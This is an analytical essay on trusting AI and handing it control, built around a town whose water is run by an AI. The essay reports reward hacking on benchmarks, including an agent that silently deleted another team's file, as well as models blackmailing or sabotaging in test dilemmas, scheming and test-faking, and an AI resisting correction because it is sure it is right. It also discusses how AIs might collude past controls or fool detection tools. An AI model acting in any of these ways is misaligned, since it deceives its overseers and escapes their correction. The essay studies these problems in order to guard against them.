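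The group found the comparison with workers helpful and said it was somewhat dissatisfied with its own terms. It had wanted to stop people from denying that they were planning a handoff on the grounds that the AIs would stay in a data centre and a human would approve every decision. The critic's proposal addresses that denial at least as well, because an approval that nobody has time to think about counts as poor oversight. It also allows for degrees. But exposure has to be measured alongside oversight. The town might inspect its AI twice as often as last year and still be in more danger if it has since closed the borehole. Workers are also a reassuring comparison partly because millions of people with different interests find it hard to act together, which copies of one AI might do much more easily.

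### When refusing is costly

The group suggests that, as a rough rule, people should hand off trust only to trustworthy AIs. Some safety researchers disagree and think it could plausibly be right to give up control while there is a serious chance that the AIs are *scheming* (secretly working against the people they appear to serve), because the alternatives might be worse.

The council's threshold for handing over irrevocably, *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*), assumed that refusing costs nothing. If refusing costs *C*, the council has to compare *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* with −*C*, and it should hand over when

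*p* > (*L* − *C*)/(*L* + *G*).

With *G* at 1 and *L* at 10,000, the threshold falls quickly as *C* rises.

| Cost of refusing (*C*) | How confident the council has to be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 1% |

Suppose the salty borehole is making people so ill that *C* is 9,000, and the council thinks there is only a 20% chance that the AI is trustworthy. Handing over has an expected loss of about 8,000, which is less than 9,000, so the council should hand over even though it should expect a disaster.

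This is forced reliance rather than trust, since the council thinks the AI will probably betray the town. Nor has the council learned anything about the AI, because *C* lowers the threshold without raising *p*. If the minutes record that the council "decided to trust the system", a later council may assume that somebody had good evidence for trusting it.

The calculation also assumes only two choices. If the town could bring in water by tanker for a few years while it studied the AI, at a cost of 2,000, this would be better than either handing over at 20% or refusing outright. The AI would then have to be about 80% likely to be trustworthy before handing over was better. People can also raise *C* themselves, by racing a rival or letting a borehole silt up, and those who estimate it may want to hand over. If the council asks the AI how bad refusing would be, a power-seeking AI could gain power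 by exaggerating.

### What safe deference would take

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, sets out what a deliberate handoff would require. By deference he means letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and making strategic decisions. Full deference combines both kinds of handoff, because people use the AI for everything and would be in trouble if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt thinks that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that gaining more time would be much better, but that rushed deference is probably the best option available if there is no way to gain time.

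For deference to go well, the AIs have to meet four requirements:

- They aren't scheming. Greenblatt considers this a large part of the difficulty, but mostly leaves it to other work.
- They faithfully pursue people's interests, and do so competently, on long, open-ended and confusing tasks whose results nobody can check.
- They are wise, in the sense that they judge well even where they get little or no feedback on whether they were right.
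- They are *corrigible*, which means that they accept correction. Some group of people, or an institution that people run, keeps the final say on questions such as how to govern the Earth in the long run.

He would defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, at roughly the level of top human experts. Such AIs are less likely to scheme than stronger ones and easier to oversee, and they might still work more than 30 times as fast as people.

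The first AIs don't have to be perfect if they improve their successors. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation is good enough to make the next one more aligned, wiser and more competent. He is fairly confident that something like this exists but doesn't know how hard it is to reach. Staying in it also takes effort, which he measures as a tax on progress. If the AIs need two months of work to reach the next level of capability and the tax is 50%, they need the equivalent of another month to keep that level safe. If the tax is 1,000%, they need another 20 months, and a rival that skips the safety work will overtake them unless they can slow it down. Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of staying in the basin with a lead of about a month.

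The second requirement gives the AI discretion in Baier's sense, and the first and third concern its motives and competence, so together they come close to trustworthiness. The fourth is a safeguard against mistakes about the other three as long as people can correct the AI against its will. Once people fully defer to the AI, they can correct it only if it lets them, so the fourth requirement also depends on the AI's motives. A republican would add that the AI still dominates people who can give it orders only with its permission.

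### How developers might justify deferring

Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people in his field should aim to replace themselves safely with AI and leave aligning superintelligence to their replacements. He thinks that human oversight will fade gradually. If AI agents finish 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, a researcher who spent one minute on each task would need almost a week without sleep to review a single day's work, so any approval she still gave would no longer protect anyone.

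Clymer compares the AIs with the people they would replace. People leak secrets, make mistakes and sometimes collude with wrongdoers, so replacing them could improve safety. Developers would have to show that the AIs are at least as skilled as the human experts, which he thinks ordinary tests can establish. They would also have to show that the AIs are trustworthy, by which he means that their behaviour in tests is representative, in every way that matters for safety, of their behaviour in use. This definition leaves out goodwill, commitment and every other motive, but it identifies what the council couldn't learn from 74 clean passes.

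He offers four arguments that developers could combine.

1. *The AIs are aligned and will stay aligned.* If they behave well in conditions like those of the real task, and aren't faking, they will probably go on behaving well. Nobody can rehearse years of research in advance, so the AIs would extend the tests to harder tasks as they went along. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. After a small nudge the ball rolls back, because the AIs notice the fault and repair it, but a hard enough knock sends it over the edge. He doesn't know whether alignment really works like this.
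2. *The AIs can't get round controls that other AIs operate.* Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power in Romania for years although most of the army and many senior officials hated him, because they found it hard to organise against him. Developers could make it similarly hard for AIs to rebel. This would work only for a while, and it might not work at all if the AIs are so alike that each can predict what the others will do.
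3. *More human research would hardly help.* Under close supervision, AIs first do the equivalent of several years of human research on whether to hand over. If people who sample the records find that the work was honest, they have little to gain from repeating it themselves.
4. *The AIs have reasons to behave.* Developers could give them different goals and limit what they can say to one another, so that each would lose if another seized power. Clymer thinks this gives less assurance than the other arguments.

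Critics concentrated on the first argument. If people can't tell good ideas about alignment from bad ones, training an AI to produce ideas they approve of will produce an AI that is good at winning approval. Clymer's answer is to train AIs to imitate how careful people change their minds in response to evidence, and to let those AIs think for much longer than people could. He agrees that this depends on the first AIs not faking. Another critic asked what developers should do when they catch an AI faking, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide better. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using a different one to check whether the faking had stopped. That is a sensible experiment, but it fails if the AI learns to fool both tools.

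Another objection applies even if the AIs aren't deceptive. Suppose a very kind musician takes charge of a country's economy and ruins it. His kindness was real, but he lacked the judgement the new job required, and nobody had seen him try to do it. Clymer replied that the AIs would be following instructions and wouldn't need to settle new moral questions. But AIs that decide almost everything about their successors will face questions their instructions don't cover, so the comparison with the musician is fair. The risk he illustrates is also why Greenblatt requires wisdom as well as alignment.

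### Good values or acceptance of correction

Developers could try to give an AI good values, so that it does the right thing without being told, or they could train it to accept human correction, so that people can stop it when it goes wrong. The AI Futures Project's example of the obedient chief executive suggests that the two aims suit different handoffs. An AI that is reliably honest and obedient won't seize power, so it may be safe to put it in a position where it could. But a decision handoff also requires good values, because if the AI's long-term goals differ from people's, things will get worse once it makes the decisions.

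Each aim has a weakness. An AI with *nearly* good values might resist correction because it is sure it's right. An AI that accepts all correction will obey a corrupt council as readily as an honest one. If the council orders it to cut off the upper streets to punish the residents for how they voted, the townspeople will wish it had values of its own.

Accepting correction can still be valuable, even from people who are usually wrong. Suppose the AI and the council disagree 100 times, and the AI is right 95 times. When the AI gives way, the town loses 1 unit if the AI was right and avoids losing 1,000 if it was wrong. If the AI always gives way, the town loses 95 units and avoids losing 5,000. Letting the AI overrule the council would be better for the town only if the AI were right more than 99.9% of the time. This result depends on the AI's mistakes being much worse than the council's, which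 is plausible for an AI that controls the whole water supply but not for every disagreement.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, combines the two aims. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values but, for now, to give higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may refuse to do something it thinks is wrong and say why, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic wants this priority because training is imperfect, and a model could have bad values without anyone, including the model itself, knowing.

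Anthropic also wants people to be able to trust Claude rightly on the evidence they have, even when Claude has better evidence. This relies on the difference between well-grounded and justified trust. Suppose Claude knows, correctly, that its values are excellent. If it overrode its developers for everyone's good, it would deserve trust, but they couldn't tell it apart from a dangerous model that was equally confident. If it accepts correction, it does what people have reason to want either model to do.

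Being good can conflict with accepting every correction. A conscientious doctor wouldn't take a pill that stopped her caring about her patients, and the more an AI cares about people, the more reason it has to resist a change that would make it care less. A doctor who might have been drugged without noticing has a reason to let her colleagues examine her, but only while she thinks they are more likely to cure her than to harm her. Similarly, an AI's acceptance of correction may depend on its opinion of the people correcting it, unless developers train it to accept correction regardless. An AI trained that way would be less likely to resist honest developers, but it would also do nothing to stop a thief who had stolen the controls. Anthropic's restriction to *legitimate* oversight is meant to exclude the thief, but it requires the AI to judge who is legitimate.

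### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about handing over control to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said this was consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they agreed that it was good. Teslo found the same resignation in her acquaintance at an AI company.

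On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a common view inside Anthropic that "humanity should surrender some decision-making power to ...". She quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", though he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". Alexandr Wang of Meta had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

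Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "absurd to suggest" that he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thought Mills had confused letting AI govern with letting it finish a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" and had a "mixed" view of letting it finish tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes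 that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" that month, so he and Amodei were condemning much the same thing, a decision handoff, in the same words. Both could keep their word and still make a trust handoff, because people can go on governing a country after its AI systems have become able to overthrow them.

Both men have also discussed limits on AI that bear on the trust handoff. Amodei said that using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems may need limits. His line between governing and finishing a task is hardest to draw here, because an AI that designs its successor is finishing a task and may also be deciding who will hold power later. This is already a practical matter, since Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times. In OpenAI's *People must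 remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". If such limits held, people would never enter the relation of overwhelming asymmetry.

Some writers outside the companies didn't believe the denials. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines *handoverism* as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He thinks Amodei's writing suggests that Amodei holds this belief, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but doubts that any company has a workable alternative ("The Plan is No Plan"). He thinks every alternative he has seen,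 except not building superintelligence, is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last.

Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from Boaz Barak, who wants to use AI to monitor and control other AI, while aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Barak's plan would also require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says he doesn't know a good way to impose one. If Mowshowitz is right, the companies' promises conflict less with Ball's silent consensus than they seem to, because people can reject an outcome and keep building what leads to it. But he hasn't shown that no alternative exists, and governments could at least work on a cap, even though nobody knows how to impose one in 2026.

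### Which tasks need trust

Much of the work people give to AI needs only appropriate reliance. A mathematician can accept a proof from a system she knows is hostile, as long as a computer has checked every step. But people can often check only part of the work. A programmer may be able to test that code written by a model does what she asked, but have no practical way to test that it does nothing else. She can rely on the model for what she can test, but for the rest she needs to know something about its motives or run the code where it can do little damage.

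Research on alignment is often uncheckable in this way, and so is advice about whether to demolish a waterworks. When its work can't be checked, alignment research needs a trustworthy AI. Concern for the people affected would be a safer motive for the AI than commitment to a role, because uncheckable work involves many cases that nobody considered when defining the role. Researchers can still follow Zanotti's advice and withhold their trust, and the work can go ahead as long as somebody could still undo it.

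An irreversible transfer of power removes that condition. The AI's acceptance of correction no longer protects anyone who is wrong about its motives, so people would need justified trust in the full sense, backed by evidence of something like 10,000 to 1. Nobody can supply that evidence in 2026. Developers can therefore help most by making such transfers unnecessary, by finding third options and keeping *C* low. If a government ever does have to hand over power at 20%, it should say that it's gambling.

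Infrastructure differs from the other cases because people may come to depend on an AI without deciding to. If an AI runs a town's water supply, the town may lose the ability to run it without anyone having voted for that, and evidence about the AI's motives won't restore the ability. The town needs a second source of water, people who can still do the work, and an estimate of how long it could manage alone. The council could get that estimate by switching the AI off for one day a year, on a date the council chooses. The test wouldn't show whether the AI is trustworthy, but if the hospital ran out of water by noon, the council would know how heavily the town relies on the AI being so.

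## How trustworthy AI should be defined and measured

A day without the AI would show the council how heavily the town depends on it. To judge whether the AI deserves that dependence, the council might turn to one of the several official definitions of trustworthy AI. These definitions cover topics such as privacy, fairness and record-keeping, but not the AI's goals.

### What the definitions count

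According to Everett, the European Commission's expert group held that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. Its guidelines turn this into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

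Both lists date from before AI agents were common. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, offer a definition for agents, which can send messages, move money and delete files. They complain that people use "trustworthiness" to mean safety, or helpfulness, or whatever else an evaluation leaves out. Their own definition has five properties that testers can measure:

- *Reliability*: the agent finishes legitimate tasks correctly and completely. Refusing a harmless request counts as a failure.
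- *Robustness*: it behaves as intended even if someone has hidden malicious instructions in a document it reads, or its tools return garbled data.
- *Safety*: it stays within its permissions and asks for confirmation before risky steps such as payments.
- *Social-ethical alignment*: it treats people fairly, doesn't manipulate them, resists emotional pressure and protects other people's private information.
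- *Operational integrity*: it keeps to its budget, recovers when a tool fails and leaves a record that auditors can follow.

The items on all three lists concern either how a system performs or what people and institutions around it can do.

| Definition | How the system performs | What moves it | What people and institutions can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Robustness and safety; fairness; societal and environmental well-being | Nothing | Oversight; data governance; transparency; accountability |
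| NIST framework | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; fair | Nothing | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Qi and colleagues | Reliability; robustness; safety; social-ethical alignment; most of operational integrity | Nothing directly | Records for auditors |

Some items could go in more than one column. Fairness depends partly on error rates, as when a program misses more skin cancers on dark skin, and partly on who can complain about the errors. But no reasonable sorting puts anything in the middle column. Social-ethical alignment comes closest to being about motive, but Qi and colleagues define it by behaviour, so an agent that treated people fairly only while somebody was scoring it would meet the definition.

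Leaving out motive made sense for Bob's X-ray classifier, which has no plans that could change when it isn't being observed, but it makes less sense for an agent, whose trustworthiness depends partly on its motives. Some researchers do include motive. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a list by the psychologist Bertram Malle that includes benevolence and ethical integrity.

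The right-hand column also has a problem, because its items describe an arrangement between people and a system and aren't really properties of the AI. If the company that supplied the town's system closes, nobody is left to hold accountable, and the system becomes less trustworthy by the EU group's standard even though its software hasn't changed. These items are still worth demanding, but researchers neglect them. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found that most concentrate on technical attributes such as robustness, at the expense of the social and institutional setting. They also call trustworthiness a contested concept, "shaped by those with the power to define it". For example, a company that may choose which column to report can make almost any system look trustworthy.

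It would be clearer to call an AI trustworthy only for its competence and motives, and to call an arrangement *safe* if people could cope with the AI turning out to be untrustworthy. A safe arrangement can include an untrustworthy AI, as when a computer checks the hostile system's proofs. An arrangement can also be unsafe even though its AI is trustworthy, and the townspeople might live happily in an unsafe arrangement for centuries without knowing whether their AI was trustworthy.

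Qi and colleagues partly accept this distinction, since they apply their definition to the whole deployed system, including its instructions, tools and guardrails, and not just to the model. In one trial, they tested an agent, designed fixes for its failures and retested it. Violations fell from four to one across 24 scenarios (from 16.7% to 4.2%). That is a good reason to adopt the fixes, but a guardrail that stops an agent from deleting a database doesn't remove whatever led the agent to try.

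### What questionnaires measure

Psychologists usually measure trust by asking people directly ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") or by having them rate a series of statements and combining the ratings. Everett points out that a widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single score.

Suppose two residents rate the town's AI from 1 to 7 for reliability and integrity. One gives it 7 for reliability and 1 for integrity because she thinks it is brilliant but cares about nobody. The other gives it 4 for both. Each has an average of 4, so a researcher who saw only the averages couldn't tell them apart. But the first resident relies on the AI without expecting goodwill and may be resigned to it, while the second is lukewarm about it.

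Separate scores for performance and morality would solve that problem and also show what kind of system people are thinking of. Everett describes a preprint on 20 AI systems in which judgements of performance better predicted people's trust in Google Maps, while moral judgements better predicted their trust in autonomous killer drones.

Even a perfect questionnaire about trust would measure people's attitudes, not the trustworthiness of the system. In one review of research from many countries, average trust in AI ranged from about 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. AI systems surely don't deserve that much more trust in Malaysia than in Spain, and some of the gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales.

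### When trust and reliance come apart

Attitudes are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI. Some of the explanations contained deliberate mistakes. The researchers first hid the sources, then labelled them correctly in one round and swapped the labels in another. The students thought aloud as they chose the explanation they preferred, and said how confident they were.

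The students trusted human experts more than AI but said they used AI more. They thought teaching assistants knew the subject and understood where students struggle, but avoided asking them for fear of looking stupid or being a nuisance. They expected AI to make mistakes and used it anyway because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student, who called AI "terrible at math", said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

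The student who is stuck at 2 a.m. is describing dependence on AI, and changing his opinion of it would not give him anyone else to ask. Pal and colleagues similarly argue that citations and honest statements of uncertainty may improve students' judgement of AI without reducing their use of it, and that universities should also make it less embarrassing to ask a person, for example by letting students ask anonymously.

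Eight volunteers from one discipline can't show how common this pattern is. The researchers also relied on what the students told them instead of observing how often they consulted either source, and students may find it more respectable to say they distrust AI. But larger studies have had similar results. Everett cites a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but then changed their minds roughly as often in response to each.

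### Formulas for appropriate reliance

Researchers can directly observe how people use advice. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 such studies, and about half of them use a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both measures cover only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's answer is right, but not both.

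*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person held firm, counting only cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a water inspector answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether samples are safe, with these results:

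| Inspector's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. So she usually accepts good advice but also gives in to bad advice more often than not. Someone who relied on the AI perfectly would score 1 on both measures, someone who always followed its advice would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1.

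Accuracy, the most common measure in the 22 studies, gives a different impression. The inspector would have been right 55 times on her own and was right 79 times with the AI's help. She would have been right 85 times if she had obeyed it every time, and 95 times with perfect reliance. Judged by accuracy alone, she would have done better to obey the AI every time than to use her own judgment as she did. That may be good advice if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if one of the four AI mistakes she caught would have poisoned people at the hospital.

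The 0.4 comes from only ten cases, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.74. Better AI makes the rate harder to estimate because such cases become rarer. If the inspector is right and the AI wrong in only one case in 1,000, researchers need about 10,000 questions to collect ten such cases. They can plant errors instead, but people who catch planted errors may not catch the subtler ones that a very capable system would make.

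The review's studies differ from real work at a waterworks, since 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers and seven used a simulated AI. Their results are still a useful check on the official lists, which emphasise explanation and transparency. In these studies, explaining the AI's answer by examples or by the features that influenced it had no effect on appropriate reliance. Making people think for themselves before accepting the advice helped, and so did giving them a second opinion.

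Neither formula works when nobody can tell who is right, because a researcher must first sort the cases by the correct answer. That is possible for water samples but not for a recommendation to demolish the old waterworks. If the researcher used the AI's answers as the standard because they were the best available, the inspector's ten cases of being right when the AI was wrong would count as cases where she was wrong and the AI was right. She switched in six of them, so her relative AI reliance would be 36/50 = 0.72, much the same as before. The six times she gave up a right answer would count as good judgement, and the four errors she caught would count as stubbornness. The AI is never wrong by this standard, so relative self-reliance would be 0/0 and the measure could no longer show a problem.

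The formulas assume that a person can attempt the question alone. A generation later, nobody in the town could, so there may be no first answer to compare.

The formulas also miss one danger even when everyone knows the right answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *overreliance*, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from *overdependence*, a lasting habit of letting AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. An inspector who accepts correct AI advice every day for ten years makes no mistakes and has perfect relative AI reliance throughout, but she may still forget how to test water.

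### What benchmarks measure

*Benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks, measure the AI's own conduct. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test covers *reward hacking*, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without properly doing the job. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

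| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order near the top is less certain, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

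A model that rarely cheats may still behave badly in other ways, so Qi and colleagues are right to report their five properties separately. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The model with the lowest cheating rate is a later version of GPT-6 Astra, which tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

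Testers can also count only the cheating they notice. NIST warns that its figures on cheating show what its analysis tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The measured rate would be too low for a model that hid its cheating well. Undetected cheating distorts measures of competence too, because a model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

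An average also depends on how testers choose their scenarios. Qi and colleagues define an agent's trustworthiness as its expected score over the situations it will meet in real use. Suppose the town's AI handles 99% of ordinary days well but only 60% of floods, and one day in 1,000 brings a flood. Its expected score is 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.60, or about 99%, so its poor performance in floods barely lowers the average. Testers can give rare disasters more weight, as Qi and colleagues suggest. If each flood counts 100 times as much as an ordinary day, the score drops to about 95%. The council would still find the 60% score for floods more useful than either average.

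Perfect scores also need careful interpretation. After Qi and colleagues applied their fixes to 13 systems, two scored perfectly on 100 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real use, a system that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them. By the same reasoning, a system that causes a disease outbreak every three or four years on average could go ten years without causing one.

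### Training for the test

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) treats cheating on minor tasks as a sign of problems where more is at stake. This is a reasonable warning, but a low rate of cheating on such tasks is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere, partly because models can recognise tests and developers can train them on similar tasks.

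*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to train a model to resist temptation. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional dilemmas that gave it a reason to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why to resist, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

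Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation, so those figures alone make the problem look closer to solved than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

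The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This improved the test score just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the training text, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. The model had never practised resisting temptation itself, so its good score was more likely to reflect something general about its character.

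Gray Swan keeps its tracker's test items private so that they stay out of training data and models can't memorise them. But a developer can still invent similar scenarios and train on those, as Kutasov and colleagues did. A test score therefore means little unless the developer also discloses whether it trained on anything resembling the test.

### What each position would measure

The four positions on trust imply measuring different things. If people can rely on AI but not trust it, as Ryan argues, they need to know how often it fails, at which tasks, and how badly. Ferrario would also measure how much people check the system, but his measure too starts from the system's performance.

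Those who think people could trust a far more powerful AI need evidence of its motives, including evidence that they would hold when nobody was watching and nobody could retaliate. An error rate isn't enough, because an AI that does its job to protect townspeople's health can have the same error rate as one that does it to avoid retraining.

If people can only depend on an overwhelmingly powerful AI or resign themselves to it, the most important thing to measure is how much power they still have. The council should then measure whether the town can refuse the AI's decisions and manage without it, and whether this is getting harder. Republican and fiduciary theorists would look for duties that somebody can enforce against the stronger party.

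These targets don't compete, since a system can do well on one and badly on another. But they can't share a score either. An average would let a falling error rate make up for a lost borehole, and it would need a number for the AI's motives, which somebody would have to make up. A useful specification of trustworthy AI would therefore have four parts and no total. The town's reports for two different years, with invented figures, might look like this:

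| Part | Second year | Thirtieth year |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Unsafe water on six days, according to the council's laboratory | Unsafe water on no days, according to the AI's own instruments |
| Refusing and leaving | The town can manage for 40 days without the AI and could replace it in 20 | The town can manage for half a day and would need 200 days to replace it |
| Enforceable duties | The supplier answers to a court, which has upheld one complaint | The supplier has closed, and nobody has taken over its duties |
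| Motives when unobserved | Not established; audits separate from training found nothing wrong | Not established; nobody in the town can run an audit |

The AI has improved if judged only by its error rate. The council could announce a year without errors, even though every other part of the report would show that the town was in much more danger than before.

#### Error rates

The council should report errors separately for each task and for emergencies, and state how many cases each figure is based on and who measured it. The zero in the thirtieth year is weaker evidence than the six in the second, because the AI now produces the evidence about itself. The council should also list decisions that nobody can score, such as the demolition of the waterworks, so that readers don't take a good record on chlorine as evidence about them.

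#### Refusing and leaving

A simple measure of whether the town can leave is the time it can manage without the AI divided by the time it needs to replace it. In the second year this is 40/20 = 2, and in the thirtieth it is 0.5/200 = 0.0025. Above 1, the town could switch the AI off and survive until the replacement was ready. Nobody has to understand the AI to calculate this ratio, and the council can estimate how long the town would manage by switching the system off for a day. The council can also track the ratio over time. If it falls from 2 to 1.5 in a year, the town still has time to train more engineers.

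The council's power to refuse is harder to measure. If the council overruled the AI 50 times and the AI complied every time, this would be evidence about the AI's conduct, not about the council's power. Only refusals that work without the AI's cooperation, such as closing a valve by hand, should count as evidence of that power.

#### Enforceable duties

Here the report should say who owes the duty, who can enforce it and whether anyone ever has. It should also compare the penalty with the gain from a breach. Suppose the supplier can save 2 million by not replacing the filters. The fine is 10 million, but the chance that a court would find out and impose it is only one in ten. The expected penalty is therefore 1 million, so the supplier can expect to gain 1 million by breaching its duty.

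Better records would raise the chance of catching a breach. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, criticises forms of oversight in which a person only has to approve what an AI agent does, because someone who understands nothing can meet that requirement by approving everything. He proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form a third party can test. For example, the town's AI might record that it cut off water to the upper streets because the reservoir was below 40% full, and that it would otherwise have left the water on. An inspector could look up the reservoir's level that night and see what the AI does the next time the reservoir is at 45%.

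A made-up reason could also come with a condition, but people can check the condition and may find it false, which they can't do with a vague assurance. Lumbroso's examples of people working this way come mostly from his own software projects, and he presents them as illustrations, not as evidence that the method gives better results. The method also works best for choices that come up repeatedly, unlike the town's decision to demolish its waterworks, which can't be repeated under different conditions.

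#### Motives when unobserved

Developers can report some relevant evidence, including which audits they kept separate from training, how many times they retrained the model after it failed one, and how often the same methods detect bad motives that researchers have planted in models. They can also report whether a model's conduct changes with its beliefs about who is grading it, as Højmark and colleagues did. Any of these might reveal a bad motive, which would be reason enough to keep the AI away from the reservoir.

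None of them measures whether the AI would go on protecting the town once nobody could correct it, which is what the council most wants to know. Nobody can measure that yet, either by testing the AI or by looking inside it. The report should therefore include a line for it marked "not established", although the official definitions leave it out.

How much this gap matters depends on the rest of the report. In the second year, the town can use a system whose motives it doesn't know because it can replace the AI with time to spare and take the supplier to court. By the thirtieth year, it can no longer do either. The council should decide in advance how low the ratio for leaving may fall while the AI's motives are still listed as "not established". It should set that limit above 1, because a town whose ratio has already dropped below 1 may not have time to recover.
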